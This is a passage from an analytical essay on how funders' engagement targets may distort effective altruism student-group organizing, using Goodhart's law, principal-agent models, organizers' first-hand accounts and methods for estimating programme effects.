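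In the causal variant, the funder's own action breaks the link between the measure and students' commitment. Students who go to EA Global may be more committed than those who don't, mainly because committed students are more likely to apply. If a funder sees this and pays for a whole fellowship cohort to go, attendance will rise, but many of the students will be no more committed than before. The conference may make some of them more committed, but the funder can't infer that from figures on students who went by their own choice.

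In the adversarial variant, someone's goals differ from the funder's. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. "Adversarial" is a harsh word for the version that best fits a student group, since the organizer may sincerely want her group to survive. In this version, the funder changes what she wants by adding the count to her existing goals. She may have started out wanting good discussions, but now she also wants a high count, and when the two conflict she sometimes chooses Bob.

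*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional category doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections have some force for student groups. The adversarial category covers both an organizer who invents members and one who spends an extra hour with Bob, and a funder should treat them very differently. The regressional effect would make high counts misleading even if no organizer knew about the target.

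Hawking advised leaders to suspect Goodhart's law more as an organizer's count of engaged members rose. Whether this is good advice depends on the kind of errors organizers make. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal.

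Suppose nearly all organizers miscount their engaged members by one or two, but a few report everyone who finished the course. A report of nine probably comes from a good group. A report of 30 probably comes from an ordinary group whose organizer counted very generously, so a funder that always chose the highest count would do worse than one that chose a group reporting nine. If no organizer ever miscounted by more than two, a report of 30 would come from an excellent group.

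### Rewarding the work a funder can count

An organizer can count every member correctly and still neglect Alice. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), using a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. In their best-known example, critics fear that teachers paid by test scores will neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

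In the simplest version, the worker cares only about how many hours she works in total, not how she divides them. She enjoys the work up to a point, so she will do some of it without a bonus, and she will divide her time as the employer asks. If the employer then pays a bonus for one task, she gives up some of that bonus with every hour she spends on the other, so she moves all her hours to the task that pays.

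Imagine an organizer who would gladly work ten hours a week for a fixed stipend. The funder asks her to spend five recruiting and five preparing for difficult discussions. Suppose the group's value is the product of the hours she spends on each, because a group needs both members and good discussions. The group is worth 5 × 5 = 25. With a bonus for each new member, she might work 14 hours, all of them recruiting, and the group would be worth 14 × 0 = 0. The funder would see her working harder and recruiting more people. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured work is essential in this way, the best contract of the kind they studied is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

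Real organizers care how they spend their time, and few would give up discussions completely for a small bonus. A more general version of the model allows for this. Provided the worker still does some of each task, a bonus for the measured one is worthwhile only if this is greater than zero:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra hour of measured work displaces.

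Suppose an hour of recruiting is worth 3 and an hour of discussion is worth 5. If each extra hour of recruiting displaces 0.8 hours of discussion, its net value is 3 − 4 = −1, and the funder shouldn't reward recruiting. If it displaces only 0.2 hours, its net value is 2, and some reward makes sense. The fraction can be negative when doing one task makes the other easier. An organizer who has prepared good answers to Alice's objections may find it easier to recruit at the next fair, in which case rewarding recruitment would encourage her to prepare more. So the model supports Hawking only if recruiting takes a good deal of time away from careful discussion. Aung's description of organizers with a few hours a week suggests that it does, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

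Another approach that follows from the model is to divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. In a student group, one organizer could run the stall and the sign-up list while another led the discussions. That would be difficult for the many groups that have only one active organizer.

None of the funders' published terms offered organizers pay per member, so the bonus in the model corresponds at most to an indirect reward. Holmstrom showed in 1982 that indirect rewards can also be powerful. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) explains that an employee on a fixed salary may still work hard because good results now will raise her future pay. The effect is strongest at the start of a career, when it can lead people to work too hard. A student who hopes for a job in the movement is in that position, and she may still want to be known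 for a high count of engaged members even if her stipend is flat.

How much this distorts her choices depends on what she thinks future employers will notice. If they mostly care how a candidate thinks, as Gertler reported, she might improve her prospects more by spending 20 hours arguing with Alice than by recruiting four Bobs. But she would have to know that to act on it, and most of the published goals she could read were numbers of people.

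## What organizers reported, and whether the targets were the cause

In 2023 Dave Banerjee resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group and explained why on the movement's online forum. He compared groups like his to "factories" for people who want to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). He described specific decisions about individual students, which makes his account useful.

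### Five students at Columbia

Banerjee had become committed very quickly himself. About three months after getting involved, he went to EA Global in San Francisco and then to a retreat. Almost everyone he met told him that AI safety was the most important problem, and he knew too little to argue. He went home agreeing with them and soon became president.

Banerjee also led a fellowship cohort. In its last week he asked the five students which problem they thought was most pressing. Two chose AI safety, two chose global health and one chose climate change. The two who chose AI safety had never studied or worked on AI, and he later thought this should have worried him. Instead he spent his time getting them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and didn't follow up with the other three.

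He then hosted a retreat for new members from Columbia and three other universities, partly because he felt "all good community builders" did. He liked the atmosphere, but afterwards he felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced anyone to take effective altruism seriously. He knew convincing people wasn't necessarily the point of a retreat, but he realized he had been aiming for it anyway.

A target for highly engaged members doesn't explain Banerjee's choice very well, though the choice resembles Hawking's prediction that an organizer judged by a count would favour students who agree quickly. CEA's definition favoured no particular cause, so an organizer who cared only about the number would have had as much reason to follow up with the two students who chose global health as with the two who chose AI safety. Banerjee had come home from his own retreat convinced about AI safety, which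 seems a likelier reason, and he mentions no quota from a funder.

Banerjee warned that his tone was more aggressive than he intended. He also suspected that he was overestimating how much discussion leaders influence students, because those who became highly engaged mostly had similar views to begin with. He decided that he had been "duped" after rereading Hawking's *Bad omens in current community building*. Reading it may have helped him notice the pattern, so his account is not independent support for Hawking's theory.

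### Replies from MacAskill and McCurdy

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, replied that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, such as high estimates of the risk from AI. He thought the problem could be worse in local groups, because organizers want their group to succeed and new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. By this explanation, an organizer who wants to know whether she is doing well may choose the easy count even if no funder asks for it.

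Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, replied that CEA was also worried about how groups reasoned. It interviewed organizers and put counterarguments to them. One of the most common reasons for turning a group down was that its organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding them or the main arguments about them. CEA told those organizers to read more and apply again. McCurdy admitted that, even with the interviews, CEA sometimes accepted people it should have turned down, and that it accepted some students who were still learning.

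Such an interview can catch an organizer who repeats arguments she doesn't understand. It is less likely to catch one who understands the objections but spends her week with students who don't raise any. McCurdy also said CEA held back part of its stipends until the end of the semester to check that organizers had done what it required. She didn't say that the requirements included a membership target.

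Another former organizer wrote that they had left their university's group after an almost identical experience. They were "quite certain" that CEA would have funded them if they had lied and said they prioritized AI safety. They weren't willing to lie, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Still, an organizer who believes a funder wants a certain answer may give it, even if the belief is wrong.

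### How CEA decided on renewals

The best evidence of pressure from a funder comes from hbesceli, who managed CEA's Community Building Grants from 2018 to 2021. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026), he writes that CEA decided whether to give a group more money mainly by examining case studies of members who had gone on to potentially valuable jobs. He now thinks that was a mistake because it gave organizers "a strong incentive" to push members toward careers CEA would recognize, even if an organizer doubted CEA's judgement or the career didn't suit the member. Organizers often gave members career advice, so a student's decision could affect whether her adviser's grant continued. He says he would be wary of a university careers counsellor with the same incentive.

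The published terms set no quota, but CEA did want to see job placements, and an organizer might have guessed that. hbesceli finds it "difficult to tell" whether the incentive changed anyone's behaviour, and he doesn't describe any organizer who pushed a member into the wrong job. He also thinks that counts of engagement distort less than counts of career changes. His time on the programme ended before Banerjee became president, so it can't directly explain what happened at Columbia.

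Some organizers thought the condition was narrower. In an online discussion, a commenter who worked in AI safety said a local organizer funded by CEA had told them that further funding depended on how many people the organizer directed into longtermist careers, which aim to improve the long-run future. Another commenter had heard much the same from several people. The head of CEA's groups team replied that CEA and its own funders did care about career changes, but also about new organizations, useful partnerships and how welcoming a group was. The team head added that CEA had no list that set the value of one kind of job against another, and relied on judgements it couldn't fully explain in public.

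Both accounts could be honest. If a funder keeps its reasoning private, organizers have to infer the rule from the grants it renews, and they may infer a stricter rule than the funder applies.

An organizer from EA Lund, in Sweden, disagreed with hbesceli about the result, saying that the group pursued a range of goals "regardless of what would make CEA fund us more" and that most groups probably did the same. Gemma, a volunteer organizer in Britain with a day job, said that she had never depended on CEA's opinion of her work, so she had tried to put on events that people she admired would want to attend. One would expect this from an organizer without financial pressure, but her events were partly for experienced members, so they are a poor comparison with a first-year fellowship.

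### Organizers without a quota

In *Things EA group organisers need to hear*, Kenneth, a former organizer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes pursuing a proxy that no funder seems to have set. One semester he helped lead the EA group, ran a new animal advocacy group and took five classes. People had implied to him that every convert meant lives saved. He started to judge himself by how much he was doing, so he created more forms, events and procedures, but attendance fell. He later called this "Goodharting" and decided that small jobs, such as getting the time and place right in the newsletter, had been more useful. His group received less support than many others.

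A student who ran Oxford's AI safety group for a year gives a milder account. The student took the job because nobody else seemed likely to, largely copied the previous year's plan, and tried to act as an imaginary ideal organizer would. The group kept putting on talks that took a lot of work, even though its keenest members were happy with just the socials.

Banerjee's sense that good organizers held retreats was common at the time, and other organizers had encouraged it. tlevin (2022), in *University Groups Should Do More Retreats*, argued that retreats should perhaps be a group's top priority, because they got people to change plans that they had only discussed in the fellowship. He guessed that 5 to 10% of those who attended made a major change in their priorities, which would be two or three people at a Harvard retreat of about 32. In August 2023 he withdrew most of the argument, partly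 because of Banerjee's post and not because any target had changed. He now thought groups should mainly help students learn and become good at useful things, through discussion and working together on campus.

Two AI safety groups have since published fuller records. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes the group that Lucy and Josh founded at the University of British Columbia for the 2024–25 academic year. They set their own goals, the first of which was to get one to three students really excited about AI safety. About 50 people joined their programmes, and around seven former participants now work in the field. But when students in the technical course rated how far they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI, the average rose only from 3.41 at the first session to 3.69 at the last, and the median stayed at 3.5.

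Even that small rise may not show that anyone changed their mind, because 22 students answered the first time and only 16 the second. If those 16 had all answered both times without changing their ratings, the increase would be due entirely to the loss of the other six, who would have averaged about 2.7 at the start. The ratings were anonymous, so nobody can check whether this happened.

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative had a much more successful year in 2025–26, with more than 15 members going into paid fellowships or full-time jobs. Its organizers advise other groups to pick out talented people during the introductory course and invest heavily in them. Banerjee regretted doing something similar, but the Georgia Tech organizers look for different qualities, including the ability to change plans in light of new evidence and awareness of one's own uncertainty. A student like Hawking's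 Alice might score well on both. One commenter credited the group with introducing them to the risks they now work on full-time. Another, from a different university, called it the "gold standard".

Other former organizers are also glad they did the work. In *Student group organising is hard and important*, Bella (2025) writes that some people she met became very important to her, and that she got her job at 80,000 Hours after its staff met her at an event for organizers. A commenter credited serious student organizing with leading to MATS and to BlueDot Impact, which runs large online courses on AI safety. These achievements are substantial, but they are little evidence about the students a group put off.

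### Telling the explanations apart

The accounts suggest at least six reasons why an organizer might neglect critics or a group might end up with few of them. More than one can apply to the same group, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A funder's target | Organizers spend less time with critics once they know the target | Meeting notes from before and after, in groups with and without the target |
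| Sincere belief in the stakes | Volunteers push as hard as paid organizers who hold the same beliefs | Organizers' stated beliefs, compared with how they spend their time |
| Social reward | Organizers push harder when their friends and prospects are in the movement | Similar groups with close and distant ties to it |
| Inexperience | The same organizer listens better in her second year, or with a good mentor | Feedback on the same organizer over two years |
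| Pay | Conduct changes when a stipend ends, even if the goals don't | Groups that lost stipends and groups that kept them |
| Students already agreed | Students' views barely change during the course | Surveys before and after, including students who drop out |

There is good evidence that organizers' beliefs affected their outreach. Josh, a founder of the British Columbia group, thought AI had at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade, and he was confused when students who heard the arguments didn't change their plans. Most of the group's members cared more about present problems such as bias and deepfakes. The founders later focused their programmes on extreme risks anyway, though they weren't sure how well students received the change.

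Organizers' beliefs can also lead them away from the work that most easily raises their numbers. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* argues that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline", because AI systems may soon do the safety research themselves. It recommends that groups prioritize professors and graduate students with relevant skills. Georgia Tech's organizers reached a similar view in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, their review of 2024–25, and planned to spend less time training new undergraduates. A group that only wanted more course completions would be unlikely to neglect first-years. But organizers who think they have two years left may also decide that they don't have 20 hours to spend on a sceptic.

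Banerjee describes social reward more directly than any other cause. When he said he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety, people in the movement approved and didn't ask why. When he later expressed doubts, he had to defend them. MacAskill had felt similar pressure, although he had no student group to report on. Social influence can also be welcome. In *Rekindling the Fire*, McCurdy (2024) says she already thought the 10% giving pledge was right but took it only after members of her group did. She considers such encouragement one of the main things groups offer, provided people are acting on their own values and organizers don't recruit aggressively. An organizer may find it hard to tell whether a new member is acting on her own values or wants to fit in.

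Social reward and targets are hard to separate completely. An organizer who has never read a funder's goals may still pick them up from mentors and from people she admires at conferences. If funders' goals shaped Banerjee's idea of a good community builder, a target could have influenced him even though nobody gave him a quota. To test this, someone would have to ask organizers, preferably before they have read a well-known post about Goodhart's law, how they define success and where they got that definition.

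Inexperience also explains some of what happened. Banerjee became president within months of joining, and his inexperience showed at his retreat, where all the guests were newcomers. tlevin had advised that fewer than half should be. Bella points out that student organizers have often never had a proper job and usually have no manager. They may have at most a year to learn before running the whole group. If inexperience is the main problem, mentoring should help even if the targets stay the same.

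There is less evidence about pay. Banerjee called his own stipend "outrageous" but said it hadn't made him take the role more seriously. A commenter suggested that pay can change an organizer's beliefs slowly and without her noticing, in which case Banerjee could be wrong about its effect on him. A better test became possible in January 2025, when Open Philanthropy stopped paying most undergraduate organizers but still let graduate students who ran AI safety groups apply. If pay was distorting organizers' choices, the undergraduates' conduct should have changed more than the graduate students'. The comparison would be imperfect, because some undergraduates may have quit when the pay stopped and been replaced by different kinds of people.

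The simplest explanation is that groups mostly find students who already agree. According to the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, almost every member who has completed a competitive fellowship, or is likely to work in the field for long, showed an interest early on. This fits the nearly flat ratings at British Columbia and Banerjee's own suspicion. But Georgia Tech would see the same pattern if organizers helped only the students who showed an early interest. Suppose 20 of 100 new fellows are keen at the start, the organizers recommend only those 20 for outside programmes, and ten get in. All ten will have been keen early, but nobody will know how the other 80 might have done if they had been recommended too.

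CEA's pilot programme offers the best chance to test whether the targets were the cause, because in late 2024 CEA published numerical goals for ten groups and not for the rest. Suppose that organizers in the pilot had held 30% of their one-to-one meetings with students who had serious objections, and that this fell to 20% a year later, while the share in other groups fell from 30% to 26%. The pilot groups' extra drop of six percentage points would be a first estimate of the effect of joining the pilot, but it would include any effect of the closer support CEA also gave them. To isolate the effect of the targets, CEA could give two sets of groups the same support and tell only one set the numerical goals.

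No funder seems to have published records like these. CEA may not have them, since one of its staff once said it had about one and a half full-time employees to cover around 100 groups. A critic also complained, in the comments on *Red teaming CEA's community building work*, that CEA had repeatedly put off public evaluations of its programmes, including the Community Building Grants, after committing to them.

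Without such records, the case against targets is stronger for some groups than for others. Organizers who held Community Building Grants between 2018 and 2021 had a financial reason to push members toward certain careers, and some probably did. At Columbia, belief and social approval explain more of what Banerjee described than targets do. The Wisconsin and Oxford cases suggest that organizers can pursue the wrong things with little pressure from any funder, so abolishing targets would probably not solve the problem.

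### Whether organizers were still too zealous

CEA's remark in 2024 that organizers were no longer overzealous fits a talk McCurdy gave that autumn. She said grantmakers were enthusiastic about EA groups again, but many potential organizers were not. Some thought the work had low status or would look bad on a CV. EA's reputation had suffered since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's most prominent supporters.

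CEA was recruiting someone to lead the pilot at the time, and McCurdy was trying to persuade people to become organizers, so both had a reason to stress the shortage of enthusiasm, but their description is still plausible. Commenting on hbesceli's post in 2026, a member in Switzerland said that organizers there still asked newcomers to question the movement's answers and decide for themselves which problems mattered most. This comment and the account from Lund are some evidence that groups had not gone back to their old habits, although people happy with their groups may not notice who has left.

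Pressure within CEA has grown since then. In *Growing requires growth*, a farewell post from 2026, McCurdy describes how CEA introduced "must-hit" targets as part of its growth effort. Some teams had previously treated meeting 80% of their goals as a good result, and she wanted staff to understand that they needed to "run through walls" to meet the most important ones. She paired the targets with CEA's principles about putting impact ahead of the numbers.

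These targets applied to CEA's employees, and nothing in the post suggests that CEA passed them on to students as quotas. But some of those employees advise student organizers, and an adviser who badly needs a number to rise may convey that pressure to them. McCurdy also moved much of the groups team's time to the growth project, and she says the team's work with groups suffered. With less time for each group, staff would be less likely to notice an organizer who was ignoring her critics.

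hbesceli suspects that funders still commonly judge groups by members' careers, though he says he doesn't know. When McCurdy replied to him in June 2026, she accepted that every measure carries some risk of this kind and asked for evidence that CEA's actions were harming the community. Another commenter pointed to the movement's 2024 survey, in which overall satisfaction had stayed stable, although people who had been involved longer were less satisfied. Most of the growth effort came after that survey, so it can't show whether the new targets did any harm.

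## Estimating what a group changed with comparisons and later surveys

CEA (2020) reported that a grant helped the group at Brown University go from no highly engaged members to 37 within a year, by the organizer's own count. The grant's effect is the difference between 37 and the number the group would have had without it, which nobody could observe. If other students would have started the same activities anyway and reached 30, the grant added only seven.

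CEA ran into this problem at Stanford, where 195 people joined introductory fellowships in 2020. It thought the full-time organizer it funded deserved much of the credit. But several committed graduate students had also joined, and a new research initiative on existential risk had started around the time of the grant.

To estimate a programme's effect, an evaluator has to find similar people, or similar groups, that went without it. Counting more participants doesn't remove the need for this comparison. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traces more than 600 people from nine AI safety fellowships and finds that around 80% still work in the field. If 80% of equally good applicants who were turned away also work in the field, the fellowships made no difference to that figure.

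### Lotteries near the cut-off

The most reliable way to get a fair comparison is to decide by lottery who gets the programme. On average, the winners and losers are alike even in ways nobody can measure, such as ambition, so a large difference between them later is probably due to the programme. In 2021 Haydn, a commenter on CEA's quarterly update, suggested that CEA use some randomness in choosing who came to its events and which shortlisted universities got an organizer.

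Another commenter supported the idea but pointed out that a lottery among all applicants would give some places to weaker candidates. If 80,000 Hours had 500 requests for advice and room for 250 people, it would presumably otherwise choose the most promising half. Haydn then proposed giving places to the top 150 and drawing lots for the other 100 places among the 200 people nearest the cut-off.

The table uses invented values to show how much this matters. Advising is worth 2 units for each of the top 150, 1.1 for each of the next 100, 1 for each of the 100 after that, and 0.5 for each of the last 150.

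| How 80,000 Hours fills 250 places | Total value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The best 250 | 410 | none |
| The best 150, then a lottery among the next 200 | 405 | about 1% |
| A lottery among all 500 | 292.5 | about 29% |

The loss from the smaller lottery depends on how well staff can rank people near the cut-off. A third commenter thought they probably couldn't do this well, having found it extremely hard to order candidates without a clear metric. The commenter added that candidates ranked 100th to 200th would probably seem very similar.

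There is some evidence that early ratings are an imprecise guide to how people turn out. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale. The average hardly changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, so a half-point gap between two applicants is weak evidence that one is stronger. The two who turned out strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Yale's interview scores also did not predict who would stay involved.

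The commenter who raised this drawback still thought the study was almost certainly worth doing, because nobody had yet run a randomized study of this kind. CEA answered other comments on the update but not this proposal.

A lottery near the cut-off also measures the effect only on borderline applicants, who may gain more or less than the best ones, and it needs a lot of people. Suppose a lottery admits 100 applicants and rejects 100, and 20% of those rejected later take a valuable job. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if about 38% or more of those admitted did too. Few student groups turn away close to 100 people, and a group that admits everyone has no rejected applicants to follow.

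### Using a cut-off that already exists

An evaluator can sometimes get a similar comparison from past decisions, using a method called regression discontinuity. The commenter who objected to the cost of a lottery suggested it as an alternative. Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70. Among rejected applicants, the share who later work in the field rises with their score, and the trend would reach 13% at 70. Among admitted applicants, the share is 20% at 70 and rises with higher scores. The difference of seven percentage points at 70 is the estimated effect of admission on someone at the cut-off.

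Comparing applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff works only if the score decides who gets in. If staff admit a few favourites who scored just below the cutoff, the two groups are no longer alike.

None of the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit had published any comparison, although they reject most of their applicants and keep the scores. The audit proposes that they check which applicants were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, which public profiles often show. The programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use the scores this way. They would also have to pool their data, because many are small. ARENA, for example, takes about 30 people at a time and LASR Labs takes 12 to 16.

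Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, objected to randomizing its places. He thought advanced AI might be only a few years away, so "every MATS cohort counts", and that choosing even slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time. That is a reasonable objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to regression discontinuity, which doesn't change who gets a place.

CEA could try the same thing with organizers who narrowly pass or fail its approval interview, if it scores the interviews. Finding enough of them would be difficult, especially since those who fail can try again after six months.

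### The conference that changed very little

Without a lottery or a cut-off, an evaluator has to look for people who resemble the participants. Two organizers of EAGxAustralia, a regional conference held in Melbourne in September 2023 with CEA's support, tried this in *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees*. They surveyed attendees just before the event and again about six months later. They also surveyed people who hadn't attended, whom they found mainly through a mailing list and Facebook groups, using the same questions. 78 people answered both times, 38 of them attendees.

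The organizers compared how much each group had changed, a method called difference in differences. In the six months before the first survey, attendees had been to an average of 5.7 EA events and the others to 3.1. If those averages had later risen to 6.7 and 3.6, the estimated effect of the conference would have been half an event per attendee, the difference between a rise of 1 and a rise of 0.5.

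Hardly anything changed in either group. The survey had 20 numerical measures, including how many friends people had in the movement, how they ranked different causes and how recently they had volunteered or applied for a job. The only significant difference was in donations, which rose by A$43 among attendees and fell by A$1,263 among the others. The organizers didn't believe the conference had caused this. Some Australians give once a year, just before the tax year ends in June, and only the first survey's six-month window included June. When the organizers removed the likely annual donors, the gap shrank to A$341 and was no longer significant.

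The comparison group was not a close match. At the start, attendees had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement and the others had 4.9, probably because more of the attendees were students. Difference in differences allows for unequal starting points, but it assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the conference. Students' lives tend to change faster than settled professionals' lives. If the attendees were already becoming more involved, the conference would have looked more effective than it was, yet the study still found no effect.

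The sample was also small. A commenter estimated that a study of this size had only a 22.8% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 on the survey's scales, the result if a fifth of attendees moved up one level. An 80% chance would have required about 200 people in each group. The study is therefore decent evidence that the conference didn't transform the typical attendee who answered, but weak evidence against a modest effect.

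The result is even weaker evidence about rare, large effects. If one attendee in ten had changed career because of the conference, a sample of 38 would have contained about four of them, and many of the questions weren't designed to pick up such a change. A member of CEA's events team welcomed the result but didn't expect it to change CEA's strategy, since CEA thinks much of the value comes from a few people who find a job or a collaborator. That may be true, but then CEA needs a way to find those people and estimate what they would have done otherwise.

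The organizers suggested that a larger conference choose at random which of about 60 borderline applicants to admit. With 30 people in each group, the comparison would probably detect only a very large effect. Another attendee thought it would be better to turn away 30 accepted applicants at random, because borderline applicants seldom include the most committed people. One of the organizers thought this would sacrifice too much and proposed tracking people who were accepted but couldn't come, combining data from several years of conferences. That would take few resources, though people who drop out may be busier or less keen than those who attend.

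CEA's published totals allow a crude comparison of the same kind for student groups. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of highly engaged members rose by about 38% in the groups outside the pilot. At that rate, the pilot groups would have grown from 36 highly engaged members to about 50, but they reached 84, roughly 34 more than expected. That is somewhat encouraging for the pilot, but CEA chose those ten universities because they were unusual, and their organizers had a published target for the number of highly engaged members.

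### Asking successful people what helped them

In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people it already thought promising and asked what had helped them. CEA used the survey to argue for campus work. Of the 242 people invited, 217 took part. Open Philanthropy paid each of them $200 for a survey that probably took about three hours, so it got far more detailed answers than an ordinary feedback form would provide.

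Respondents rated 34 organizations, writings and meeting places. Each of these influences earned 1 point if it had slightly helped someone, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot. Each respondent could give the top rating up to three times. An influence lost the same number of points for equivalent harm. Open Philanthropy also calculated weighted scores by multiplying each person's points by a rough guess at the value of their career.

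Staff then divided the points for local groups among the 66 groups that respondents mentioned. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard got 44% of the unweighted points and 53% of the weighted ones, according to Open Philanthropy. The published range of 40 to 55% comes from these figures and covers only the credit given to local groups. All groups and online forums together got only 10 to 20% of the credit given to the 34 influences, so the groups at the four universities probably got under a tenth of that total.

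The points scale affects the ranking. Suppose two people say group A helped them a lot, while three say group B helped them and ten say it slightly helped. Group A wins by 20 points to 19. On another scale that isn't obviously wrong either, with 2 points for "helped" and 4 for "helped a lot", group B would win by 16 to 8.

The results also depended on how the question was asked. Local groups came first or tied for first on the weighted measures when respondents named influences without a list, but fourth or seventh when they worked from the list of 34. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth gave inconsistent answers to the two kinds of question.

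The four universities' share may also reflect more than how well their groups were run. Those groups were older than many others, so they had more time to produce successful members. Some respondents had founded or run the group they credited, and running it may have helped them more than anything the group offered ordinary members.

### The people the survey left out

Rose acknowledges in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey is "primarily data about success stories". Open Philanthropy probably did not invite anyone whom a group had put off completely.

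Surveying only people who succeeded can make a useless course look valuable. If 1,000 keen students take a course, 1,000 equally keen students don't, and 20 from each group go on to important work, a survey of those 40 would find that half had taken the course. Many of those 20 might sincerely say it had helped, even though the success rate was 2% in both groups.

The same mistake can make organizing itself seem to help a career more than it does. When CEA advertised its Campus Specialist jobs, it answered worries about career prospects by naming five former organizers who now worked in the movement. A commenter objected that this ignored "the denominator", since many committed members had once organized a group. The commenter added that their enthusiasm could explain both the organizing and the later job. CEA agreed and said it would edit the passage.

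Open Philanthropy repeated its survey in 2023 with 329 people. Asya Bergal, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports that 25% of them named a university group, without a list to prompt them, among the four biggest influences on their careers. 80,000 Hours came second with 20%, and CEA's conferences third with 12%. This is good evidence that many successful people still credited university groups with influencing their careers, but Open Philanthropy had again chosen people who were already doing valuable work or seemed likely to.

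In a broader sample, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a similar share of respondents (25.6%) named EA groups among the largest influences on their ability to do good. More respondents named personal contacts, the 80,000 Hours website and the charity evaluator GiveWell. The survey was open to anyone in the movement, so it included many people with ordinary careers, but it too would have missed most of those who had left.

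Training programmes that survey their own graduates have the same problem. MATS (2026) heard from 123 alumni and warned that its survey favoured engaged and successful ones. It treats the credit alumni gave the programme as their own view, "not a controlled estimate". A student group could avoid this bias by tracing a random sample of everyone who signed up five years earlier.

### Grading each case

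CEA used a more modest method for ten of its larger 2019 grants. It surveyed 145 group members and judged that 86 had taken significant action based on a good understanding of the movement's ideas. CEA then graded each case by how much difference it thought the group had made.

| Grade | Cases | CEA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | A technical researcher who said a group retreat had led to new friends, workshops and career advice, and had made this career more likely |
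| Moderate | 19 | A student planning a master's and then a PhD in a priority area, who would probably have chosen a less useful path without the group |
| Weak | 64 | Someone at an organization close to the movement, who thought they wouldn't have considered the job without the group |

A plain count gives the ten grants an average of 8.6 successes each, but only 2.2 per grant were moderate or strong cases. If a group deserves 90% of the credit for a strong case, 50% for a moderate one and 10% for a weak one, the 86 cases add up to about 19 successes. If it deserves 30% for a weak case, the total is about 31. CEA published no such percentages, but the example shows that most of the uncertainty comes from the many weak cases.

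The grades are still guesses. CEA's staff judged how much difference each group had made using what members said about their own choices, and the example of a weak case sounds at least as dependent on the group as the example of a strong one. Fewer people answered than CEA had expected, and those who did may have been the most enthusiastic. Even so, the grades make clear that the 86 cases were not all equally good, and the examples show what CEA meant by them.

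### How many groups a fair test would need

Suppose CEA wanted to know whether closer support raises the average number of students per group who become highly engaged each year from six to eight, the goal it set for its pilot. Each group's count would vary from year to year by luck even if its average stayed the same. The simplest model of such counts is the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. Under that model, a group that averages eight will fall short of eight in about 45% of years, and a group that averages six will have at least eight in about 26%.

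A standard approximation gives the number of group-years needed on each side of the comparison, where one group observed for one year is one group-year:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (8 + 6) / (8 − 6)² ≈ 27.4

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. 8 + 6 is the combined variance, and the denominator is the square of the difference CEA wants to detect. Rounding up, CEA would need 28 group-years with the closer support and 28 without it.

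The 2024 pilot had ten groups. If CEA had supported five of them, chosen at random, a one-year test would have had only about a 22% chance of detecting the improvement. Collecting enough data would have taken six years, and nearly all the original organizers would have graduated by then. Supporting all ten and comparing them with ten similar groups would have taken three years, but few universities like Oxford and Harvard are left for the comparison.

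Real groups probably vary more than the Poisson model predicts, because some have a gifted organizer or a much larger campus. If the variance were twice the average, CEA would need 55 group-years on each side. Several years of data from the same group are also less informative than the same number of years from different groups, since a strong campus tends to stay strong.

Large effects are much easier to detect. If universities with a group averaged eight new highly engaged students a year and similar universities without one averaged two, about three group-years on each side would be enough by the same formula. But a university without a group has no organizer to report those two students, so someone else would have to look for them and apply the same standard to them as to the eight.

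## Judging a group without rewarding pressure on members

A funder has to decide whether to renew grants long before it could collect that many group-years of data. In the meantime, it can change what it looks at so that organizers gain less by concentrating on the students who agree fastest. Organizers and critics have suggested several ways to do this, most of them cheap, though a determined organizer could game any of them.

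### Testing what students understood

For its 2022 accelerator, CEA asked organizers to put a quiz into the survey that students filled in after the fellowship. The quiz takes each student a few minutes and requires almost nothing from the group. It rewards teaching more than recruiting, since an enthusiastic student who has understood little should do badly. But the survey misses students who dropped out, so a group could raise its average by losing the students who found the material hardest.

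An organizer who thought the quiz affected her grant could also teach the answers. When a commenter asked whether the quiz was available anywhere, CEA offered details by private message. Keeping the quiz private doesn't help much when organizers hand it out themselves. A funder could instead draw ten questions each term from a bank of 60 and ask them in both the first and last weeks. If students who complete the course average 6 out of 10 at the start and 8 at the end, the course may deserve credit for only the two-point gain.

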